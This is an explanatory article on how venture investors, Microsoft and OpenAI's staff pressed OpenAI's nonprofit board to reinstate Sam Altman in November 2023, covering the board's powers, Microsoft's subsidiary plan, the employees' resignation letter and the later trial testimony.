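# The Investor and Microsoft Push to Reinstate Sam Altman at OpenAI, November 18 to 21, 2023

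## Who controlled OpenAI and who stood to lose when Altman was dismissed

OpenAI is the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. On Friday, November 17, 2023, its board of directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Late on Tuesday, November 21, the company announced that he would return under a largely new board. In the four days between, venture capital firms lobbied for his return, Microsoft offered to employ him and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. None of these parties had a vote on who ran OpenAI. Their influence stemmed largely from the organization's structure and from what each of them had at stake.

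Many of the terms became public only later. Some appear in the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a merger decision. Officials read internal documents from both companies for it, but the published version has many redactions for commercial confidentiality. Other terms came out in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused Altman of betraying its charitable purpose. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in 2026 and the judge dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Reporters at GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case and caution that the latest exhibits are a partial record, which Musk's side selected to support his claims.

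### The nonprofit board and its powers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, OpenAI, Inc. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, benefits all of humanity. In March 2019 the charity set up a for-profit company that could take investors' money, employ the staff and sell products. The charity kept control through a company it wholly owned, OpenAI GP LLC. The for-profit's 2023 operating agreement made OpenAI GP LLC its manager, in charge of strategy and daily operations. An investor could therefore put billions into the for-profit without getting a vote on the charity's board.

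OpenAI had been open about this with investors. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) quotes wording from 2019 under which the for-profit's main duty was to advance the OpenAI Charter, the organization's statement of principles, and the mission took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit." The firm's lawyers thought such language may have complicated the directors' duty of loyalty when the board dismissed Altman. The language also seems to have weakened any later complaint that the board had failed to protect investors' returns.

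Investors in venture-backed startups usually take board seats, hold preferred shares with special privileges, and help hire and fire senior managers through the board, according to Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025). OpenAI's investors had no such role in hiring and firing. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* explained at the time that the charity's bylaws, which date from January 2016, let a majority of directors add or remove directors. The board in effect chose its own members. Dismissing the chief executive also took only a simple majority. Since October 2025 it has taken two-thirds of the for-profit's non-employee directors, according to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026).

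At the start of November 2023 the board had six members, which the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* pointed out was few for a company reportedly worth $80 billion. Several senior directors had left in earlier years, often citing conflicts of interest. Three members worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

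A majority of the six-member board was four, so the three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote. Once the four had removed Altman and Brockman from the board, only four directors remained and three votes were enough. The independents therefore still had a majority when Sutskever changed his mind three days later.

### The dismissal of November 17

The four directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, on Thursday night that they were about to dismiss Altman and wanted her as interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon Pacific time on Friday and 

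published the announcement immediately. In it, OpenAI (2023) said the directors had lost confidence in Altman after a "deliberative review process" found that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board," but gave no example. Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman but wanted to keep as president, resigned within hours. The directors' fuller reasons emerged gradually, many of them under oath. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to oversight. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. McCauley testified about a "toxic culture" in which others copied the dishonesty,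 and about growing doubts that the board had any meaningful oversight of the for-profit company, Piedmont Exedra reported.

One of the complaints concerned the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Toner and McCauley learned of from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner testified that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. According to documents that GeekWire read, Altman answered that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the directors had been discussing a chat product for months. He conceded that he probably had not emailed them about the release. At the trial he rejected the wider charge of dishonesty.

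Almost none of this was public in November 2023. Investors, employees and Microsoft had only one sentence about candor as an explanation, and outsiders guessed at the reasons. The Economist suggested that the directors may have thought Altman was pursuing new products with too little concern for AI safety. The Competition and Markets Authority later examined whether Microsoft had anything to do with the decision, and concluded that the decision was unrelated to the partnership or to any concern about Microsoft.

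### What Microsoft held

Microsoft's executives learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did. Murati phoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. By then Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI's for-profit company: $1 billion in July 2019, up to $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023.

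In return it had a share of future profits, capped at a multiple of the sum invested. Anything above the cap would go to the charity. The cap may not have constrained anyone much. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to colleagues in July 2019 that it was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining." If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to profit mainly through Azure, its cloud computing business.

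Microsoft's commercial rights were at least as important as its profit share. It had an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology, with exceptions that included artificial general intelligence and the rights OpenAI kept for itself. It was building the models into its search engine, its office software and Windows. Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing, and OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure, so each company depended on the other. Microsoft's license to existing models would be worth less if the people who would build the next ones went elsewhere.

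Microsoft's formal say in running OpenAI was small by comparison. Under the 2019 agreement, investors who had contributed a majority of the money had to approve certain "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and a merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed about 85 percent, so it could block any of these alone. The 2023 agreement likewise limited investors' votes to what the Competition and Markets Authority called typical protections for a financial investor. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who handled corporate deals, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI, but confirmed that its approval rights covered converting the for-profit into a different kind of corporation. These statements are consistent if "voting rights" means a vote on who manages the company, since Microsoft had only a veto over particular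 transactions.

Microsoft also had no seat on any OpenAI board. The 2019 and 2021 agreements gave it the right to appoint a director of the charity, but Microsoft never used the right, and the 2023 agreement did not include it. A seat might have changed little, because four votes would still have been a majority on a board of seven. A Microsoft director might not have had any warning either, since even Brockman, the chairman, did not know that the meeting to dismiss Altman was taking place.

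Microsoft's reported 49 percent stake in OpenAI was an interest in the for-profit company's capped profits, although many people at the time misleadingly described it as ownership of OpenAI. It gave Microsoft no part of the charity, which chose the management, and no matching share of votes. Nor was it equivalent to 49 percent of an ordinary company's stock. When OpenAI replaced the capped interests with conventional shares in October 2025, it put Microsoft's earlier holding at 32.5 percent "on an as-converted basis" (as if the profit rights were already shares), excluding recent funding rounds. That number reflects the terms of 2025 and cannot be applied directly to 2023, but it does suggest how loosely people were using "owned". After the exchange, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent and the charity 26 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and the charity still appoints the for-profit's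 directors.

Still, Microsoft was not a passive investor. Murati testified that Altman told her in 2022 that it was important to reach a $100 million revenue target to keep Microsoft's investment coming. In January 2023, Altman asked Nadella whether he had "any preference" about when to start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella replied that sooner was best. Microsoft acknowledged to the Competition and Markets Authority that it had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019. In UK merger law, this means the ability to sway a company's policy, which falls short of "de facto control," the ability to determine it.

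### What the venture investors and the staff held

The venture investors, including Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital, Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global and Andreessen Horowitz, had much less to bargain with. Most had bought in through an April 2023 tender offer, a sale in which outside investors buy shares or profit interests from employees at a set price. The sale totaled $300 million at a $29 billion valuation, or about 1 percent of the company. The buyers got a place in the order in which OpenAI would pay out its profits, but limited leverage and no control, according to Mathews (2023) in the Fortune article *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*.

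The venture firms were more exposed than Microsoft. If Altman and the staff moved to Microsoft, it would have them as well as its OpenAI license, while the venture firms would hold claims on the profits of a company that had lost its staff. Some of the firms looked into suing the board.

When the board dismissed Altman, Thrive, an OpenAI investor with money at risk, was leading a second tender offer at a valuation of $86 billion. On paper, that price nearly tripled the value of the April buyers' holdings in about seven months, ignoring the caps on their returns. OpenAI's more than 700 employees held equity that they could not sell on a stock exchange because the company was private, so they depended on Thrive's purchase to turn some of it into cash. Mathews wrote on November 20 that the deal would likely fall through without Altman. The staff therefore had a direct financial reason to want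 him back, whatever they thought of him as a manager.

The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, as the board pointed out when it announced the dismissal. This was meant to let them put the mission ahead of the share price, and on November 17 they were able to do so. (The board's assurance did not cover Sutskever, who was an employee.) But the directors could not replace the funding, computing and labor that others supplied. Investors could withhold future funding where their contracts allowed it, and employees could resign without relying on any contract term. Microsoft could try to withhold the computing that OpenAI's products ran on, as Fortune (2023) noted during the crisis. It is unclear whether Microsoft could have done this lawfully, since its contract also obliged it to build supercomputers for OpenAI.

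Writing in a newsletter before the outcome was known, Mathews (2023) argued that if Altman returned, it would prove that Altman's own design had failed, because OpenAI would not have managed to take billions from a large technology company and stay free of its control. Altman has come close to agreeing. According to California Insider, he said on a podcast that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work," and he called this a governance failure. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him at the trial, he said that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors.

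## How the venture investors pressed the board

The venture investors' effort to reinstate Altman had been "in the works" from the minute the board sacked him, one person involved said, according to Unique Tokens' *OpenAI staff and investors swing behind Altman returning as CEO*. The investors also wanted a new board. By Sunday morning they were reviewing candidates for director, including Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as Mollman reported in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return* (2023).

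Most of the detail about that weekend comes from unnamed sources. Many of them were probably on Altman's side, and they had reason to make his return look inevitable. On Saturday one leading investor was confident of removing the board by the end of the weekend. The Irish Times (2023) reported that some investors treated Altman's reinstatement as "almost a foregone conclusion." The directors did not reinstate him that weekend, and late on Sunday they appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive.

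### What each firm did

Thrive seems to have done the most. Its founder, Joshua Kushner, was visiting the record producer Rick Rubin in Malibu when the board dismissed Altman. When he came out, he had one missed call from Altman and about 20 from his own partners. "And so we just immediately went to war," he told Stern (2025), in *The New World*, a profile of the firm. Thrive's partners kept a video call running for five days. Altman told Stern that Kushner did not leave his hotel room for 72 hours.

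Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said on the record that his first call that Friday was to Kushner and that the two spoke around the clock for the next five days (Beltran, 2023, *How Joshua Kushner created a VC powerhouse with Thrive Capital*). Lightcap had expected a panicked investor, but Kushner asked how he could help. Lightcap was one of the executives pressing for a new board, so Thrive was in direct contact with its allies inside the company.

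Thrive's actions toward the directors are much less certain. Stern writes that it "reportedly" used its connections at Microsoft, pressured other investors, shaped press coverage and prepared class action lawsuits. But Kushner refused to discuss specifics, and Stern acknowledges relying mainly on open sources for this part. The profile is admiring and not always accurate. For example, Stern wrongly calls Brockman the chief technology officer and describes Thrive as the only significant outside investor with an incentive to bring Altman back, though Khosla Ventures plainly had one too.

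Khosla Ventures campaigned publicly for Altman's return. Its founder, Vinod Khosla, posted on X that the firm wanted Altman back at OpenAI but "will back him in whatever he does next," NDTV reported. Khosla had become OpenAI's first venture investor in 2019 with $50 million, which he said was twice as large as any other initial investment he had made in 40 years. The firm got a 5 percent stake, according to *Vinod Khosla details how much his venture firm had on the line* (Mathews, 2023). At the $86 billion valuation of the pending tender offer, that stake would be worth about $4.3 billion on paper, ignoring dilution and the cap on returns.

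The evidence on Sequoia is thin and comes only from anonymous sources. Unique Tokens reported, citing three people, that Sequoia and Thrive had been in touch with Microsoft and Altman over the weekend to explore next steps. The sources referred to Sequoia as a firm rather than to individuals, so it is unclear what part Alfred Lin, a Sequoia partner, played.

Unnamed sources said early in the weekend that Microsoft was working with Thrive and Tiger Global to bring Altman back, according to The Japan Times. On Monday, unnamed sources again named Tiger Global among the firms seeking his return, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman*. Tiger Global declined to comment, and it is unclear what the firm did beyond supporting the effort.

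### The advisers around Altman

Altman also ran his own effort from his house in San Francisco. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that he had enlisted Chris Lehane, a communications consultant, and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, along with former staff and a legal team. Lehane encouraged him to engage on social media, and Chesky sent a journalist negative information about the board. Altman repeatedly insisted that every director who had supported his removal should resign. He also reportedly told Murati, then the interim chief executive, that his team was doing opposition research on her and the people responsible for his dismissal. Altman has said he does not remember telling her this.

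Stern noticed that the press coverage from those days suggests Altman's side had a better publicity operation than the board did, and guessed that Thrive was partly behind it. Lehane and Chesky are a simpler explanation, although Thrive could have played a part too. Altman also had prominent supporters who spoke up without prompting. On Friday night the angel investor Ron Conway called the dismissal a "Board coup" and "irresponsible" in a post that Fortune (2023) quoted. The directors had published almost nothing in their own defense.

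### The plan that Forbes reported

On Saturday, November 18, Forbes described a plan to force the board to give way. Slashdot's *OpenAI Investors Plot Last-Minute Push With Microsoft To Reinstate Sam Altman* quotes the main passages. Four sources told Forbes that venture firms had discussed working with Microsoft and senior employees to restore Altman. A single source described the plan, which combined a mass revolt by senior researchers, a refusal by Microsoft to supply cloud computing credits, and a possible lawsuit by investors. These were meant to convince Murati and the remaining directors that their position was untenable, after which Sutskever and D'Angelo would probably leave.

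The source misjudged Murati and D'Angelo. By Sunday, Murati was among the OpenAI leaders pushing for the board to resign, Fortune (2023) reported, and D'Angelo kept his board seat.

The revolt took place and spread well beyond senior researchers. Three senior technical staff resigned on Friday, and on Monday nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to resign too, though they never had to carry out the threat. It is unclear how much the venture firms influenced the revolt. Forbes's sources described discussions with senior employees, which is much less than organizing a letter that hundreds of people signed.

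The press coverage contains no evidence that Microsoft withheld any cloud credits, only an unnamed source's view that it could. The possibility may still have weighed on the directors. Mollman noted that Microsoft had not necessarily delivered all the money it had committed, and doubted whether OpenAI could stay in business without Microsoft's continuing support. The directors could have reached the same conclusion without anyone making a threat. Microsoft also had a reason not to withhold the credits, since its own products used OpenAI's models.

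*OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing*, by Tong, Hu and Godoy, cited unnamed sources who said some investors were working with legal advisers on Monday to consider a lawsuit. One of Mathews's sources expected several firms to contribute to a suit, though it was unclear what they would allege. Khosla raised the prospect on the record. He told Bloomberg that if D'Angelo changed sides as Sutskever had, there would be "a smooth path" to Altman's return, and if not, "it's a multi-month legal battle." The next day, the board agreed to take Altman back, and no firm appears to have sued.

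### Why a lawsuit was a weak threat

The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman sat on the board of a charity and owed their duties to the charity, whereas an investor in an ordinary startup might claim that the directors had breached a duty to shareholders. Minor Myers, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, told Tong and colleagues that nobody was quite "in the seat of an injured investor." Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, said that investors would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to sue. Courts give directors wide latitude over business decisions, including bad ones, and Weitzel pointed out that a board may dismiss a visionary founder. The for-profit was also a limited liability company, a form that lets the parties narrow these duties further by contract.

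OpenAI had given investors an unusually blunt written warning that they could lose their whole contribution and that it would be wise to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation." OpenAI explained that nobody could be sure what money would be for once artificial general intelligence existed. The for-profit had no obligation ever to make a profit, and its duty to the mission came first. OpenAI also displayed the warning on its website, according to heise online's *Investments are donations*. An investor who had accepted these terms would struggle to argue that the board had broken a promise to protect the investment.

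Khosla's own recollections would not have helped, because they describe an investor who overlooked the terms rather than one whom OpenAI had misled. He said OpenAI's governance had made it "almost impossible to diligence", meaning that his firm could not properly check what it was buying. He also admitted that the firm had invested without considering that the nonprofit board, rather than Altman, had the final say. "I probably should have worried about it. But I didn't," he said, as Mathews reported.

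California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charities in the state, and was the obvious person to act if the directors had betrayed the charity's purpose. But the attorney general would have had little reason to act over the venture firms' losses.

Khosla was talking about months of litigation, while the staff were threatening to leave within days. Even a successful suit would probably have come too late to save the company, although it might have recovered some money. The threat could still have influenced the directors somewhat, since defending against even a weak suit takes time and money.

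### The money the firms could offer or withhold

The venture firms had more practical leverage in money they had not yet spent. Thrive was about to lead the tender offer for employees' shares but had not wired the funds. A person with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg that Thrive was pressing ahead on the assumption that it could get Altman back.

Sources differ on the size of the deal. Stern puts it at $500 million, of which Thrive had agreed to provide $400 million. Heeter and Clark report in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the group could buy up to $1 billion of stock. Even the lower sum would average about $700,000 for each of roughly 700 employees, although holdings varied and other investors could sell too. The tender offer gave Thrive leverage over the independent directors only through the staff, who stood to lose the payout if Altman did not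 return. Heeter and Clark report that the sale was proceeding again as soon as the board agreed to reinstate him.

Stern puts Thrive's commitment to OpenAI at around $700 million and treats all of it as money at stake. That total probably includes the $400 million for the tender offer, which Thrive had not yet spent. If so, Thrive had paid in only about $300 million and could have kept the rest.

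The firms could also fund a new company for Altman. Two sources told Forbes that Altman and Brockman were ready to raise capital for a startup if the effort to restore them took too long, and Khosla had publicly promised to support whatever Altman did. This made it harder for the directors to wait Altman out, because staff who wanted to follow him might soon have a company to join. A startup would have been much worse for the firms than his return, because they would have had to pay for a stake in it while their OpenAI stake lost much of its value.

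### Where the firms and Microsoft parted

Over the weekend the venture firms and Microsoft worked toward the same result, until Microsoft announced late on Sunday that it was hiring Altman and Brockman. Beltran (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI’s investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* that the firms could not fall back on funding a new Altman company if he was running a unit inside Microsoft. Their existing stakes in OpenAI could also go to zero.

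Microsoft was in a better position but still faced risks. Its shares closed at a record $377.44 on Monday. Beltran quoted Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, who did not see the hiring as a clear win for the company. Microsoft would have to build a new research organization and might have to write off part of its investment in OpenAI. A depleted OpenAI might also be unable to meet its contractual obligations to Microsoft.

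Microsoft had offered Altman a job, but people familiar with its thinking told Bloomberg that it would also accept his return to OpenAI if the board resigned and the company changed its governance to prevent a repeat of his firing. The venture firms needed him to return to OpenAI, so Thrive, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global were still pressing for it on Monday, after Microsoft's offer. The firms and Microsoft still agreed that the directors should leave.

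### Owners or outsiders

Khosla made the case for the campaign in an opinion article for The Information. He argued that the best companies follow their founders' vision and that the wrong board can do serious damage. He blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good and has put great weight on the risks of advanced AI. In his view, the directors had endangered benefits such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child.

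The investors' position is understandable even to someone who doesn't share Khosla's view of the directors. OpenAI had been growing quickly, the board had given almost no explanation for firing Altman, and most of the staff wanted him back. On this reading, the firms were owners trying to stop a working company from falling apart.

The venture investors' stakes did not give them control of the board. They had bought a claim on capped profits, with a written warning, from a company that a charity controlled. McCauley testified that when she joined the board, she believed OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors," Piedmont Exedra reported. The consumer group Public Citizen later argued to California's attorney general that for-profit control of the charity would be inconsistent with its legal purpose.

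On this second reading, the campaign's attempt to choose the charity's directors was more troubling than its attempt to bring back Altman. In remarks quoted by OODA Loop, Khosla has since said that he was "very vocal" about getting rid of the directors, whom he called "religious bigots." He seems to have objected to their beliefs as well as to how they had handled one decision.

The second reading seems closer to the terms on which the firms invested. Even so, they were free to lobby the board, withhold money they had not yet paid and finance a competitor, and the public evidence does not show that they did anything unlawful. Their power is also easy to overstate. Myers thought at the time that employees had more leverage over the board than the venture capitalists did. By Sunday night the firms, Microsoft and OpenAI's executives had all pressed for Altman's return, but the directors still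 appointed Shear.

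## Microsoft's job offer and the staff's threat to leave

When the directors appointed Shear on Sunday night, Microsoft had been ready for a day to hire Altman itself. Its executives had started the weekend knowing very little. Scott emailed colleagues that Murati "sounded like she had been run over by a truck" when she phoned on Friday with a few minutes' warning. Nadella testified in 2026 that he was "pretty surprised, to say the least," and thought a director should have called him first, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. He spoke with directors afterward but could not get clear answers about their reasons. He told the jury it was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

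### The subsidiary

At 7:42 a.m. Pacific time on Saturday, November 18, Nadella texted Altman to ask if he was free to talk. Altman replied that he was on a call with the board. "Good," Nadella wrote. "Call when done. I have one idea."

He did not explain the idea by text, but it was probably the plan in a message he forwarded at 8:25 that evening. In it, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer, described a new subsidiary for Altman to join. Microsoft had finished the legal work within hours and could file the papers as soon as the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday morning. The subsidiary would be called Microsoft RAI Inc., for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence." Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed." Altman answered "kk," according to the messages that GeekWire read.

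Altman therefore went into Sunday's talks at OpenAI's offices knowing he had an alternative with funding and computing power. It is unclear how much the directors knew about the plan then.

Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft estimated the cost of absorbing the OpenAI team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and their unvested equity (stakes OpenAI had promised them but they had not yet earned). That is nearly twice the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019. It averages about $32 million for each of the roughly 770 employees, although individual holdings would have varied widely.

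### The public offer

Nadella announced the hiring on X at 11:53 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday, November 19, less than seven hours before US stock markets opened. He wrote that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues," would join Microsoft to lead "a new advanced AI research team." According to Fortune (2023), Microsoft's shares could have plunged that morning because the board had refused to take Altman back, but the announcement probably prevented this.

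Altman reposted the news with the words "The mission continues." Brockman named the new unit's leaders, who appeared to include several people who had just left OpenAI (Zahn, 2023, *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*).

The arrangement was not fully settled. On Monday evening, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) cited a report in The Verge that Altman and Brockman would still go back to OpenAI if the directors who had removed them resigned. In broadcast interviews that day, Nadella said that he could not tell who would be running OpenAI on Tuesday morning, that he would back Altman at either company, and that Altman could keep his side projects if he came to Microsoft. The interviews gave the directors little reason to expect that Microsoft would drop Altman and work with Shear instead.

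Accounts differ on when the offer began to cover everyone at OpenAI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) dates it to Sunday. But Nadella's post mentioned only unnamed "colleagues," and Jones noted on Monday evening that Microsoft had not commented on hiring the whole staff. The employees wrote on Monday that they had Microsoft's assurance. According to the Competition and Markets Authority, Scott confirmed the offer publicly at 6:31 a.m. on Tuesday, November 21, when he posted that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join the new lab. Microsoft most likely gave a private assurance by Monday morning and made it public a day later. Most of the staff had signed by then, relying on a promise Microsoft had not yet made publicly.

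### What the staff wrote

The employees addressed their letter to the board on Monday, November 20. They mentioned the "newly announced Microsoft subsidiary," so they probably finished the text after Nadella's post shortly before midnight. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) reported that more than 500 of them had signed by 8:39 a.m. in San Francisco. Collecting that many names overnight would have taken some organizing, and it is unclear who did it.

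Shontell understood that one of the venture firms had helped draft the letter, but named neither the firm nor a source. This is the most direct evidence of the investors' involvement in the letter, and it is weak. The text points more toward OpenAI's executives, because much of it recounts private talks between the "leadership team" and the board, which most employees could not have witnessed. According to Fortune, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, was pressing the directors to resign, as were Murati and Lightcap. The executives and a venture firm could both have helped draft the letter.

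The signatories complained mostly about how the directors had acted. In the passages that InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes, they wrote that the process of removing Altman and Brockman had "jeopardized all this work and undermined our mission and company," and that the directors lacked "the competence to oversee OpenAI." They said the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests. According to the signatories, executives had suggested that the board resign in favor of a qualified one and had worked with the directors "around the clock" to find a solution, but the directors instead replaced Murati within two days of appointing her, "against the best interests of the company."

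The signatories also claimed the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." The charity's purpose could defensibly be read that way, but this was a disastrous thing to tell people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

The employees wrote that they would leave for the Microsoft subsidiary "imminently" unless all the current directors resigned and the board appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They added that Microsoft "has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees." The threat was a little softer than most headlines suggested, because the signatories said they "may choose to resign," and signing did not commit anyone to leaving.

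The letter and Microsoft's offer made each other more effective. On Friday, an engineer who wanted to resign in protest would have had to find a new job alone or wait for Altman to raise money for a startup. Microsoft's offer let hundreds of people threaten to leave together, because they could keep working with the same colleagues at a company that already had a license to OpenAI's models. Microsoft had so far announced hiring two executives and a few colleagues, and the letter gave it a credible prospect of hiring most of OpenAI's staff. Microsoft could therefore put pressure on the board by keeping the jobs open, without making any threats.

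### How many signed

News outlets reported different totals for the letter's signatures, mainly because they saw it at different times. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 signatures from roughly 770 employees, or about two-thirds of the staff. Zahn reported nearly 600, and Jones reported more than 700 by 3:43 p.m. San Francisco time. The Irish Times, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter, reported 747 by the end of Monday.

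*Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (Good Morning America, 2023) still gave a figure of "at least 725" on Tuesday, a minimum that is consistent with the higher numbers. Later accounts mostly give 745, though at least one gives 737. The exact total is uncertain, but these final figures all amount to 96 or 97 percent of the staff. Shontell's article put the workforce at about 700, which seems to have been too low.

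### Murati and Sutskever

Murati's signature was one of the two that mattered most. The directors had chosen her to replace Altman, but she began trying to bring him back almost at once. By Monday morning she had signed the letter demanding that they resign.

Toner later said in a deposition that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew without realizing that she was the wind. But at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, Murati said she had always been clear that she needed to provide stability and hold the team together, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of the event. The two accounts may describe different days. Murati acknowledged in her testimony that she had concerns about Altman's leadership, and the directors may have taken those concerns for support.

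On Sunday night Sutskever told the staff that Altman would definitely not return as chief executive, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. Within hours he had signed the letter, which called for his own resignation as a director. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he posted on X. He wrote that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could "to reunite the company," but he did not say that he would leave the board.

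People familiar with the situation told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that staff had been putting increasing pressure on Sutskever all weekend. According to Piedmont Exedra, Sutskever testified in 2026 that he changed his position because he feared the instability after the firing would destroy OpenAI. He described the change as "a Hail Mary," a last desperate attempt.

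Neither his post nor this testimony withdrew what he had told the board about Altman's honesty. He seems to have changed his mind about how the firing would affect the company, not about whether Altman deserved it. His memo was still secret in November 2023, so the public saw one of the four directors apologize but could not see this distinction. The other three had lost the support of the colleague whose report they had partly relied on, though they could still outvote him.

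### Would they have left?

On Monday, the three remaining directors were prepared to test whether the employees would actually quit, according to a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations.

They had some reasons to worry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, had resigned on Friday night along with a handful of other researchers, before Microsoft offered anyone a job. Scott wrote in an email to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. Because the email was private, Scott had less reason to exaggerate than the sources briefing reporters.

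Staff who disliked Microsoft could also go elsewhere. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the full cash and equity pay of any OpenAI researcher who had resigned, and invited employees on US work visas to apply. People at Meta and Nvidia advertised openings. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran the startup Inflection, posted "Come run with us!" An OpenAI investor told the Financial Times that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff. Some of OpenAI's customers were also approaching its competitors Anthropic and Cohere in case the trouble continued.

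Murati said in 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back. She has a reason to present her own intervention as decisive, but no obvious reason to flatter Altman, since she left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs a rival, Thinking Machines Lab. Her view also matches that of Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman.

There is also evidence that many signatories did not want to work at Microsoft. According to Wccftech, Business Insider spoke to current and former OpenAI employees in December 2023, and one former employee called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that employees considered Microsoft slow and bureaucratic and worried about losing money by moving there. These sources were anonymous and spoke after Altman's reinstatement, when it was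 easy to play down a threat they no longer had to carry out. But their reluctance is plausible because employees had a financial incentive to stay at OpenAI.

Thrive's purchase of employee shares, due to close in early December, was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. GeekWire's description of Microsoft's $25 billion estimate does not mention equity that employees had already earned, which was presumably what many of them hoped to sell to Thrive. An employee with a large vested stake could therefore lose a lot of money by moving to Microsoft, even if Microsoft matched everything it had planned to match. That employee would do best if Altman returned and the sale went ahead, and signing the letter was the obvious way to bring that about. Employees could also have signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board, so the letter does not show how many signed for each reason.

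Some employees probably signed because their colleagues had. Once several hundred people had signed, anyone who did not sign risked being noticed by a chief executive who might return within days. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, did not sign. He has said that he agreed the board should resign but objected to details of the letter. He also described pressure to sign, as did Business Insider's sources.

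In 2024, Toner went further, saying that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman and believed the company would be destroyed unless he returned at once. As one of the directors the letter attacked, she had an interest in playing down its significance. But employees who believed the company's survival depended on Altman's return had a strong reason to sign even if they did not fear him.

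The count of 745 is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would have gone to Microsoft, and it probably greatly overstates how many wanted to. But the directors still had a problem, because far fewer departures could have ruined OpenAI, particularly among senior researchers. If enough of them had left, the remaining employees' equity would have lost its value, and with it their main financial reason to stay. People who had signed as a bluff might then have left too.

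Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the OpenAI team "was definitely not my preferred thing," but that he considered it better than the worst outcome, in which they all left for Microsoft's competitors. At the trial, he told the jury, "We wanted to hang on to the band," and said he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk's xAI.

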